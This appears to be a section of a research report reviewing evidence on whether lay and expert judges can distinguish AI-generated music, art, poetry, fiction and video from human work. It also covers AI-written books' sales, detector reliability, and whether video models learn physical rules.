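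A failure rate of 97% is worse than guessing. The most likely reason is that most listeners made the same mistake about at least one track, such as mistaking a convincing AI song for a human one. Each listener heard only three tracks, which is too few to show whether such mistakes are typical of AI music. The respondents were also members of the public, so the result doesn't show how well musicians or producers would do.

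Listeners' taste probably affects these answers, as it does with pictures. In an experiment by Shank and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, people heard excerpts that were all by human composers and judged whether a person or an AI had composed each one. The more they liked an excerpt, the more likely they were to think a human had composed it.

There is less evidence about expert listeners. *Generative AI for Film Creation* (2025) reports on the MIT AI Film Hack, an annual event for short films made with AI. Judges who didn't know which films used AI music found the human compositions more emotionally effective. This tested preference rather than detection, and because the judges heard the music as part of a film, better film-making could also have raised the scores. The test also predates current music generators. Asking producers and session musicians to pick out unfamiliar AI songs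 in a genre they work in would be much more informative.

### Why streams do not measure quality

Deezer reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks make up only 1–3% of streams. Some people treat these figures as a verdict on AI music.

Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so the contrast may not mean that listeners reject AI music. A song the service never recommends usually gets few plays, however good it is. New uploads also compete with decades of familiar recordings, and most new songs by people get few plays too.

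A high number of streams would not show that the songs were good either. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically because someone uses software to play their own uploads and collect the royalties. If the same share were fraudulent now, genuine listening to AI tracks would be between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. That figure measures how much AI music people hear under Deezer's policies, and a blind test could still find that they like it.

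### How many experts stand behind "experts could not tell"

Ramos's April 2026 review covers text, images and voices, but not music or video. Most of its expert panels judged text such as medical reports, personal statements and training plans, so they provide little evidence about artists, film-makers or musicians.

The panels were often small. In seven of the 30 studies, between two and eight people did all the judging. Of the 17 studies that concluded people couldn't reliably tell the difference, seven used panels made up wholly or partly of practitioners, and three of those panels had eight members or fewer. The largest of the seven had 128 members, but it included medical students as well as physicians.

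A small panel can also make experts look almost infallible. Two people who rate applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. They may be unusually skilled, or the statements may have been easy to identify. Two judges are too few to estimate how well others in their profession would do.

A claim about experts in general needs many experts, even if each one judges many works. If eight experts judge 100 pictures each and average 50%, the 800 answers give a fairly precise estimate for those eight people, but a ninth might be right 80% of the time. With the number of judges as the sample size, as in Ramos's estimates, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 78%, which is probably too wide if the eight had similar scores.

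Researchers also can't find good judges by asking people how good they are. On average, the lowest-scoring quarter of Xue and colleagues' participants placed themselves at the 59th percentile but ranked at the 13th. The highest-scoring quarter placed themselves only slightly higher, at the 67th. Some of the difference in scores was luck, but a panel chosen by confidence would still include many poor judges.

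### Results by medium, judge and length

The table converts the main results to a common scale. Most of the d′ values are calculated from group averages, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Material | Judges | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait photographs, AI images hand-picked | 165 lay | 54% | 0.2 |
| Everyday photographs, one attempt by the strongest generator | 136 lay | 56% | 0.3 |
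| Art from 2024, AI pictures hand-picked | about 11,000, mostly lay | 61% | 0.5 |
| The same pictures | professional artists | 66% | 0.8 |
| Art from 2024, images from automatic captions | 3,803 professional artists | 75% | 1.35 |
| The same images | 13 artists with experience of spotting AI | 83% | 1.9 |
| Five-second video from a real first frame | 1,043 lay | 57% | 0.4 |
| Five-second silent video of speakers | about 118 students | 64% | 0.8 |
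| Short silent video of everyday scenes | 973 lay | 62.5% | 0.7 |
| Korean speech | 36 native listeners | 75% | 1.4 |

Songs are missing because the Deezer–Ipsos result can't be converted without the answers for each track. Lay judges can barely distinguish the best generators' output from real media when they see single photographs or some five-second silent clips. The only large tests of professionals used still pictures from 2024, and the artists could tell which were AI-generated.

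## Whether experts can tell: poems, stories and novels

Professional artists could pick out AI pictures that lay judges missed. In one experiment on writing, lay readers preferred AI passages that trained writers rejected, so popular success is weak evidence of whether AI has reached the expert milestone.

### Why lay readers liked ChatGPT's poems

The most widely reported test of AI poetry is in a 2024 paper by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky, and used the first five it produced for each. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, 1,634 people each read five real poems by one poet and five imitations, and labelled about 46% of them correctly. Another 696 people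 rated poems on 14 qualities, and those who knew nothing about who wrote them rated the AI poems higher than the human ones.

Few of these people knew much about poetry. About 90% read it a few times a year or less, and two-thirds were not familiar at all with the poet whose work they had to judge, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Porter and Machery think readers liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. Readers often complained that the human poems didn't make sense, and some took this as a sign that a machine had written them. The poem they most often mistook for AI work was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript".

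The two sets of poems were easy to tell apart. Davis found that a simple rule sorts about 88% of them correctly: attribute a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. That corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3, compared with about −0.2 for the readers. Davis wrote the rule after seeing the poems, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones. But its success shows that readers either missed useful clues or drew the wrong conclusion from them.

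*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes a similar contrast from before ChatGPT existed. In a 2018 test with about 1,000 crowdworkers and one expert, AI poems did better on rhyme and metre, and human poems on emotion.

### Poetry readers with more training

Four studies from 2026 recruited judges with a stronger background in literature, though none of them used established poets.

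In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people with knowledge of English poetry labelled 45% of the AI poems and 57.5% of the human poems as AI. Their d′ was about −0.3, so they scored below chance, as the lay readers had. The paper emphasises 30 AI poems that nobody identified as AI, but about 36 would be expected by chance if two people judged each poem, as the design suggests.

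*Creating a digital poet* (2026) tested a language model that had been through a poetry workshop. Fifty humanities students and graduates judged poems by established poets to be human-written 54% of the time, and the model's poems 52% of the time. Each figure comes from only 150 judgements, so a true difference of ten points would fit the data.

The third study, *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), gave 600 classical Chinese poems to each of four readers with more than ten years of schooling in such poetry. Their average macro-F1, which combines the scores for the "AI" and "human" labels, was 39%. With equal numbers of AI and human poems, random guessing would score about 50%, and giving the same answer every time would score 33%. Much of the low score may therefore be due to readers strongly favoring one answer.

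The fourth, *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), also tested whether better instructions help. Five people majoring in Korean literature ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Each set had one human poem, one ordinary poem from GPT-5.2, and one that GPT-5.2 wrote with guidance based on measurable features of form. First place earned two points and second place one. On average, each judge gave 48.8 points to the human poems, 45.0 to the guided ones and 26.2 to the ordinary ones. The gap between the human and guided poems was not statistically significant, though the paper notes that this doesn't show they are equivalent.

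### Fine-tuning on one author's books

The most informative experiment with expert readers used prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers and several AI models imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Nearly all the writers came from leading American programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual advanced degree in creative writing.

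In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) explain that the AI competed with other imitators rather than the celebrated authors themselves because judges might have read the original passages or found them online.

For each passage, a writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of what the passage should contain. The writers produced up to 450 words for $75, with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Then the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each:

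1. They cut the author's books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o summarised the content of each excerpt.
3. They trained the model to write the excerpt when given the summary and the author's name.

They left out the original passages that the writers had to imitate. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages blind, and no writer judged their own. In one task they chose the better-written passage. In another they also saw the author's original, and chose the passage closer to its style.

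| AI passages | Readers | Quality: odds ratio | Chose AI | Style: odds ratio | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | MFA-trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted | general | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | MFA-trained | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned | general | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio compares the odds of choosing it, p/(1 − p), with the odds of choosing the human passage, (1 − p)/p. So

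odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

and a ratio of 8.16 means that experts chose the AI passage 74% of the time, or about three times as often as the human one. The percentages for prompted passages in the table come from this formula.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon give different figures for the same experiment, reporting that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, and the AI text in 62% after it was fine-tuned. Each case was decided by a majority vote among three judges, which exaggerates the judges' individual preferences. If three independent judges each have a 73% chance of choosing the human text, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

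Fine-tuning, a standard kind of post-training, raised how often experts preferred the AI passages for quality from 27% to 58%, without making GPT-4o larger or changing its architecture. So for short passages, an existing method closed the gap that prompting had left. This is strong evidence that the clichés and bland voice of the prompted passages were not a fundamental limit of language models.

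Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, with a range of $25 to $276, while the MFA writers would have earned about $25,000 for that many words. The $81 covers only raw text, which a person would still have to turn into a novel. Models trained on more of an author's work did no better than those trained on less, so prolific authors weren't easier to imitate.

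The experts' preference on quality was modest, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 63%, and it was based on only 30 AI passages, each paired with three human ones. The comparison was also uneven, because the model was trained on an author's complete works while the human writers saw 20 excerpts. Those writers might have done better in their own voice. Every passage came with a summary of its content, so the test hardly measured the ability to invent a story.

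Chakrabarty and colleagues cite as independent support a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. But these were newspaper readers who chose to take part, so the result is weak evidence about experts. The team also cites a report in The New Yorker that accomplished novelists struggled to distinguish fine-tuned imitations from human writing. A repeat of the full experiment by another team, with expert judges and current models, would be much stronger support.

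### Stories of 5,000 words

A 450-word passage has little room for a plot. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) examined stories about ten times as long. The researchers had Gemini work out a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Gemini then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how explicitly the story states its themes or how often it jumps in time. A classifier that used only the answers about narrative, not style, separated human from AI stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2%. The score was 93.9% on AI stories edited for style. The AI stories tended to over-explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot. The human stories had more flashbacks, and their protagonists made more morally ambiguous choices.

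This was a test of software, so a novelist might not do as well. But 30 of the features were enough for a macro-F1 of 84.8%, and an expert reader could look for many of them without a computer. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because the AI models worked from a premise that Gemini had reduced to its essentials, while the human authors could change a story as they wrote it.

Fine-tuning on short excerpts is unlikely to solve this problem by itself. A 650-word excerpt can teach a model how an author builds a sentence, but it rarely contains both a surprise and the earlier scenes it makes us see differently. A developer could train on whole stories, but each author has written far fewer of those.

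### Why average ratings make stories alike

*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews several earlier studies that found AI fiction varies less than human fiction. One compared 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human poems and found that the GPT poems tended strongly toward rhyme, four-line stanzas and a narrow vocabulary. Another found that AI stories written from the same prompt repeat plot elements that human writers rarely duplicate. A third found that larger models sometimes produce less variety than smaller ones, so scaling may not fix the problem.

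Post-training on average ratings is one likely cause. Suppose a model writes four kinds of story equally often. Three are distinctive: each gets 10 out of 10 from a different third of readers and 4 from everyone else, for an average of 6. The fourth is a safe story that everyone rates 7. The post-training formula given earlier multiplies each story's probability by e^(r/β), where r is now its average rating. With β = 0.25, the safe story gains a factor of

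e^((7 − 6)/0.25) = e⁴ ≈ 55

over each of the others. Its share rises from 25% to about 95%, although it is nobody's favourite.

Real readers do disagree this much. In the fine-tuning experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among MFA-trained readers when they judged the quality of prompted AI passages against human ones.

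*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that current models repeat themselves and produce responses similar to one another's. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the responses formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The paper also measured similarity by converting responses into vectors. Responses to the same prompt often scored above 0.8, while responses to unrelated prompts had a median score of about 0.11. The paper concludes that developers need to change how they train models.

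Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Some responses offered several metaphors. In responses from the original study, the river appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%. The models heavily favour one metaphor, but they also use many others less often.

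The larger problem is the baseline, because two responses to the same prompt share a topic and a format and so look similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs in the original paper scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the effect is real. But neither team collected human responses, and many people asked for a metaphor about time might also choose a river.

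They also dispute the remedy. In their tests, changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety, which makes sense if the model can already produce the rarer ideas. Anyone can do this, even without access to the training process. But more varied stories aren't necessarily better, and the tests didn't measure quality.

Such repetition could also give a model away to an expert who reads ten of its poems about time and finds rivers in eight.

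### Can a model learn taste from a judge?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for its own attempts. No program can check a story as it can a proof, so the reward has to come from a judge, usually a model that predicts people's choices, as in the post-training described earlier. The generator writes several stories from one prompt, and the judge scores them. In a common version, training then makes each story more or less likely according to

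A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

where r_i is the story's score, r̄ is the average score for the group and s is the standard deviation. Stories with a positive A_i become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely.

How good the chosen story is depends on how closely the judge agrees with experts. If the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with quality as experts see it, the top-scoring story out of 100 will be about 2.5ρ standard deviations better than average. That is two standard deviations if ρ is 0.8, but only half of one if ρ is 0.2.

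A judge trained on general readers' choices could have a negative ρ. Those readers preferred the prompted AI passages to the human ones in 57% of pairs, while experts did so in 27%, so the judge would push a model towards writing that experts reject. Experts' choices should be better training data because experts agree with one another more. Their agreement on quality reached 0.67 for the fine-tuned passages. But these experts came from similar writing programmes, so a model that learned their taste might please them more than it pleased other critics.

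*CraftAlign* (2026) tries a related approach without reinforcement learning. It scores how closely a story's narrative features match those of human stories, and looks for changes that would raise the score, such as reordering events or changing the ending. It turns these changes into written advice, which a separate model uses to rewrite the whole story. In a human study, revisions based on this advice beat those from other methods. This suggests that a learned judge can make AI stories less formulaic, at least compared with other AI revisions. But the score measures resemblance to human fiction, so adding a flashback that the story doesn't need could raise it.

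Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, usually in a stronger form, because thousands of training steps give a model many chances to find whatever the judge overrates. The evidence that taste can be trained therefore comes mainly from fine-tuning on one author, which needs no judge and teaches a model to reproduce that author's taste. Learning to recognise good work in a style that nobody has yet written is harder, and it is the problem that matters to people who think imitation is what limits these models.

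### AI novels on Amazon

An 80,000-word novel is about 17 times as long as the stories in *StoryScope*. At that length, the best available evidence comes from sales.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre fiction books released between January 2023 and March 2026. The software flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated in 20% of the books. These books had 12.1% of sales in the first months after release and made up only 10% of the top-selling 5% of books. Books with no detected AI text were 62.9% of the sample and had 71.7% of sales.

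However, some AI-assisted books sell very well. The top earner with substantial AI text sold 80,431 copies in a year, for $643,000. By the second quarter of 2026, books with substantial AI text made up about 20% of observed sales, up from almost none in early 2023. These sales bring an AI-written bestseller closer, but software can't measure how much planning and editing a person did, and people may have written up to three-quarters of the text in such a book.

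Much of their success comes from volume. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly published more than 200 romance novels in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per novel. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes a man with 445 ChatGPT-written books on Amazon, some of which have never sold a copy.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied all kinds of ebooks on Amazon. New releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as how much people use a book, which they estimate mainly from its number of ratings. By this measure, the average quality of new books fell, but the number of moderately good ones rose. Books with detected AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month.

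AI can lower the average quality of books while increasing the number of decent ones. Suppose people write 100,000 books a month, and AI adds another 200,000 whose average quality is one standard deviation lower, with the same spread. The overall average falls. But about 31,000 of the human books are at least half a standard deviation above the human average, and AI adds another 13,000 at that level. AI adds only about four books good enough to rank among the 100 best human ones.

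The pattern is similar in the real data. Reimers and Waldfogel found no improvement in the top 200 books per category and month, but clear improvement further down the ranking. They estimate that AI books raised the total benefit to readers by about 7% in 2025. Less successful authors were more likely to adopt AI, which explained most of the quality gap between AI books and other books. Just over a third of the gap remained when they compared books by the same author, and it shrank between 2023 and 2025.

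Neither study tests literary merit, but Chakrabarty and colleagues include one comparison with prize-winning fiction. They measured how much of each book consists of rare phrases of five or more words that appear in a few earlier books. The average was 41.6% for top-selling books with substantial AI text, 37.2% for top sellers with none, and 19.1% for books that had won or been nominated for literary awards. On this measure, top-selling AI books are much closer to top-selling self-published books by people than either group is to literary fiction. AI would therefore probably pass a blind test against ordinary genre novels more easily than one against prize-winners.

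At least one large publisher may already have accepted a mostly AI-written novel. Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after an analysis flagged about 78% of it as AI-generated. If the analysis was right, professional editors either missed the signs or weren't looking for them. None of the 14,419 self-published books disclosed whether they contained AI text. A label might not have changed readers' opinion of the writing, since *Know Your Author* (2026) found that labelling short stories as AI or human made no reliable difference to readers' ratings.

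### How far to trust the detector

Both market studies depend on Pangram, a commercial detector. Holloway questions this reliance in *Economist Graph Shows AI-Generated Books Now Match Human Output*, citing a recent controversy over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize.

The two studies also give very different shares of AI books. Reimers and Waldfogel put the share above 60% during 2025, while the other study puts it at 20% for self-published fiction. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. Reimers and Waldfogel include nonfiction, where AI use is especially common in travel and computing, and count any book with AI text in a 1,000-word preview. The other study covers fiction released since 2023, and its 20% includes only books with more than a quarter of their full text flagged as AI. Another 17.1% of the books in that study had a smaller amount of AI text.

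That smaller category is the least reliable. Pangram's reported false-positive rate is 0.04%, but the software checks a novel in many separate sections. If it checks 200 sections and the same rate applies to each, it would wrongly flag at least one section in about 8% of entirely human novels. It would have to make 50 such mistakes in one human novel to reach the 25% mark, so false alarms are very unlikely to explain the books with substantial AI text.

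Two results also support the overall numbers. Pangram found almost no AI in books from before ChatGPT, and its estimates for later books closely matched the share that Reimers and Waldfogel would expect if AI accounted for all the growth in new releases.

AI text that detectors miss is a more serious problem for judging quality. In the fine-tuning experiment, an earlier version of Pangram caught 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which experts preferred. Its developers say the current version is better at catching disguised text. But if it still misses much of the best AI writing, both market studies count the AI books it misses as human, and AI novels are better than the sales figures suggest.

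## Whether video models learn how the world behaves

Video has to show, frame by frame, events that prose can simply state, such as a glass falling and breaking. A video model might get the fall right because it has learned something general about weight and glass, or because it reproduces something close to an example in its training data. If models learn general rules, physical errors should disappear as developers add compute and data. If they match remembered examples instead, familiar scenes will improve but unusual ones will still contain errors, which would strengthen the case for a new paradigm.

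*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides. Optimists say that a model can't predict the next frame well unless it has learned how things fall, collide and pour, and that language models learned grammar from an equally simple task. Sceptics reply that a child learns what causes what by pushing toys around, whereas a model only watches footage that somebody happened to shoot. It may therefore learn which events go together without learning which one causes the other. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the question as open.

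### Balls that roll, collide and fall

Commercial generators are hard to test for this, because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, therefore trained their own models on simulated videos. One ball rolled at a constant speed, two balls collided without losing energy, or one ball fell in a curve under gravity. The model was a diffusion transformer, the same type as many commercial generators but far smaller. It received the first three frames and had to generate the rest of a 32-frame video. Software then located each ball and calculated its speed. The error for a video was

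e = (1 / (N·|T|)) Σ_i Σ_t |v_it − v̂_it|

where v_it is the speed of ball i in frame t of the generated video and v̂_it is the speed it should have had. The sum is divided by N, which counts the balls, and by |T|, which counts the usable frames.

The team varied the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos and the model from 22.5 million to 310 million parameters. Larger datasets and larger models both reduced the error for sizes and speeds within the range covered by the training videos. For the ball at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with the largest. It could hardly have fallen further, because the software measured an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos.

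Outside that range, the largest model trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 videos to 300,000 and then 3 million. An even larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better. Yet the motion is simple, and the first three frames show how fast the ball is going. A model that had learned the general rule would have kept the ball at that speed, whatever it was.

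Further tests suggest that the models instead imitated the closest example in their training data. When a model trained only on very slow and very fast balls was given a ball of medium speed, it tended to speed the ball up or slow it down, towards the speeds it was trained on. Another model was trained on fast balls rolling in both directions. When it was given a slow ball rolling right, it sometimes made the ball turn round and roll left, perhaps because a fast ball going left was the closest match. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball straight after the opening frames, and this kind of swap happened in all 1,400 test cases. Colour had the most influence on which training example the model imitated, followed by size, speed and shape. Kang and colleagues think this order may explain why video generators often fail to preserve an object's shape.

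The models coped with small gaps in the training data. In collisions, they also handled unseen pairs of speeds well if the training data surrounded those pairs, but badly if the pairs fell outside its range.

This is less of a problem for film than it sounds, because internet video covers most of the speeds at which people walk and cups fall. But a scene has many features, and any of them can be unfamiliar. If it has 100 independent features, each with a 99% chance of being within the range covered in training, the chance that all of them are is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

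The models in this experiment were also very small. MAGI-2 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the 310-million-parameter model, and far more varied training data. With enough variety, a model might need less capacity to fit the data with a general rule than by memorising separate cases, so training could favour the rule. The experiment shows that more data from the same range doesn't necessarily teach a model the rule, but it doesn't rule out that some video models could learn one.

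### New combinations of familiar objects

Scaling worked much better when the objects were familiar and only their combination was new. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which a red ball and four other types of object, chosen from eight, fall and collide. This gives 70 possible combinations. They trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of them and tested the models on ten held-out combinations. People judged whether each generated video broke the laws of physics.

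| Combinations in training | Parameters | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 89.5 million | 3% | 24% |

Each model trained for a million steps with 256 videos per step, so the three large models used about the same compute. The fall from 67% to 10% therefore came from more varied data. The last two rows show that a larger model also helped.

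The six combinations already included every pair of object types, but two-thirds of the videos with new combinations still looked wrong. This is discouraging for film, because there are about 41 billion ways to choose four objects from 1,000 types, and no archive could include more than a small fraction of them. However, fewer than half of the 70 combinations were enough to cut the failure rate to 18%. Nobody knows how much coverage a large model needs when the objects are people, furniture and food.

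### Real experiments on film

Motamed and colleagues built the Physics-IQ benchmark to test commercial and research video generators on real scenes. They filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of dominoes falling with a rubber duck in the middle, and a burning match going into a glass of water. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a written description, and generates the next five seconds.

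Software marks the pixels that change between frames in the real and generated videos, then measures how much the two sets overlap:

IoU = |real ∩ generated| / |real ∪ generated|

Three of the four measures compare where things move. One of these also accounts for when they move, and another for how much. The fourth measure is the squared difference between pixels. Because real experiments never repeat exactly, the team filmed each one twice and scaled the results so that a second real take would score 100.

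The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 when given the three-second opening. Runway's Gen-3 had the best score from a single frame, 22.8. OpenAI's original Sora came last with 10.0.

To measure realism, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro pick out the generated video from pairs of real and generated ones. It was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, against 74.8% for the next most realistic model, yet Sora had the worst physics score. Across all eight models, the correlation between realism and physics scores was −0.46, which wasn't statistically significant. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.88 to 0.36, but it makes a strong positive link unlikely. One of Runway's videos shows an impossible sequence even though each frame looks fine. When a match touches water, a candle appears from nowhere and the match lights it.

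Bad physics doesn't fully explain Sora's low score, however. The model often cut to another shot although the prompt asked for a fixed camera, and the scoring penalises these cuts heavily. Physics-IQ also counts only the filmed outcome as correct, so a video loses points if a ball rolls in a plausible but different direction.

*RigidBench* (2026) found a similar mismatch in newer models. Of eight image-to-video models, two versions of Seedance 2.0 moved objects closest to their correct paths, but they would rank last on a measure that compares whole frames with the reference video.

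### Scores in 2026

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the benchmark and found that 69 of its 198 test videos had unclear prompts. One described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, when in fact the brush rotated and the platform stayed still. In 59 videos, movements unrelated to the experiment affected the score. The team corrected these faults and scored each video separately:

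s = ¼ · [min(1, r_MSE / v_MSE) + Σ min(1, v_M / r_M)]

Here v is the result for the generated video, r is the result for the second real take, and the sum covers the three overlap measures M. The corrections changed the order of four of the 15 pairs among six models. Grok Imagine had the highest score with the improved prompts, 34.8.

Both old and new models appear in this table, which uses the original scoring:

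| Model | From one image | From three seconds of video |
|---|---|---|
| Best models in the 2025 study | 22.8 | 29.5 |
| Sora 2, October 2025 | 42.8 | – |
| Sora 2, April 2026 | 12.7 | – |
| Sora 2, April 2026, improved prompts | 25.3 | – |
| Cosmos3-Super, June 2026 | 43.8 | 59.7 |
| Cosmos3-Super, best of several attempts | 48.9 | 63.4 |

Sora 2's score fell by 30 points in six months, although the model's name stayed the same. Rädsch and colleagues found that the improved prompts reduced unwanted camera movement, so camera movement, rather than errors in physics, may explain much of the low score in April. The October figure also comes from a single run.

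*Cosmos 3* (2026) describes Nvidia's models for robots and other physical systems, and reports scores about twice as high as the best of early 2025. The result in the last row of the table was obtained by using a JEPA-based score to choose among attempts, as in the production pipelines described earlier. Cosmos 3 differs from the 2025 models in design and training data as well as size, so its gains can't be attributed to scale alone. Developers also now aim for high Physics-IQ scores, which can raise those scores faster than it improves the models' handling of physics in general.

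*World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) tries an approach closer to a new paradigm, adding a learned internal state that predicts how a scene will behave physically. With one image and expanded prompts, a 16-billion-parameter model with this addition scored 43.0, almost the same as Cosmos3-Super without it. With ordinary prompts, the 16-billion-parameter model scored 35.0.

The large effect of wording raises a problem described in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026). When an apple falls in a generated video, the model may have learned about gravity, or the prompt may have said that the apple falls. If a language model expanded the prompt, the language model may be supplying some of the physics. This matters when testing what a video model has learned, but a film-maker can use the result either way.

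*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) breaks each prompt into questions about objects, actions and physics, which software then answers. Sora 2 scored 0.95 for objects, 0.75 for actions and 0.69 for physics, and Veo 3 scored 0.98, 0.78 and 0.68. The software's physics scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's ratings. Still, both models scored much higher for showing the right things than for making them behave correctly.

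### Tasks that nobody trained the model to do

The best evidence for general learning comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Veo 3 a picture and an instruction for each of 62 tasks, such as removing blur, opening a jar or finding the way through a maze. They also measured seven tasks more carefully and compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, which was announced about half a year earlier. On small mazes, Veo 2 found a legal route within ten attempts 14% of the time, compared with 78% for Veo 3. If all the mazes were equally hard, these rates imply that success on a single attempt rose from about 1.5% to 14%.

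That is fast progress on a task far from ordinary video-making, and it is hard to explain as copying one memorized clip. But Google hasn't said how much of the change between the two models was scale. A language model rewrites the prompts before Veo receives them, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model, rather than Veo, probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found, however, that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone. On puzzles that required reflecting or rotating an object, both versions of Veo did worse than chance.

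In a November 2026 follow-up, *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues gave the newer models Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 worked examples along with each task, without any further training. In one test, the models had to predict which of three containers a ball would roll into after bouncing off obstacles. Examples reduced the errors, but using more than two or three made the results worse. The models sometimes mixed the layout or motion of several examples, which resembles the case-matching that Kang and colleagues found. Gains were larger and steadier on tasks such as tracing a person's joints, where one example mainly showed what the output should look like.

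Film-makers could benefit even if the models learn no new physics this way, because a reference clip of the right kind of fall may work better than a paragraph describing it.

### How much physics a film needs

A film only has to avoid errors that viewers notice. Its makers choose what happens, so the dominoes can fall either way round the duck as long as the fall looks natural. In Runway's test, where the model started from a single frame, lay viewers correctly judged whether a clip was real or generated only 57% of the time. Yet the best Physics-IQ scores at the time for models given a single image were less than half of what a second real take would get.

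Film-makers can also retry. Wiedemer and colleagues ran each of their 62 prompts 12 times, which gives a rough idea of how many takes different actions need:

| Action in the video | Veo 3 successes out of 12 | Average takes needed |
|---|---|---|
| A person puts a vase down on its side | 12 | about 1 |
| A person drapes a silk scarf over a vase | 8 | 1.5 |
| Objects fall to the ground | 6 | 2 |
| A montage shows how to roll a burrito | 3 | 4 |
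| A person gets a walnut out of an aquarium with a tool, without anything passing through the glass | 1 | 12 |
| A hand rotates two metal balls in its palm | 1 | 12 |

One success in 12 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 38%, so the last two rows could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Even so, generating 12 takes costs little, though someone has to reject the bad ones. Veo 3 got the walnut out in 11 of 12 takes if the reviewer ignored objects passing through glass, a fault that a quick check would miss.

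A third option is to avoid showing the difficult moment. Directors often show a punch being thrown and then cut to the other actor's reaction. Sora's tendency to change shots lowered its score on Physics-IQ, but an editor might have made the same cut. Cutting away would fail in a test where judges can ask for another angle. Experts might also become suspicious of an action film that never shows anyone being hit.

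### A fight, a plate of pasta and a Newton's cradle

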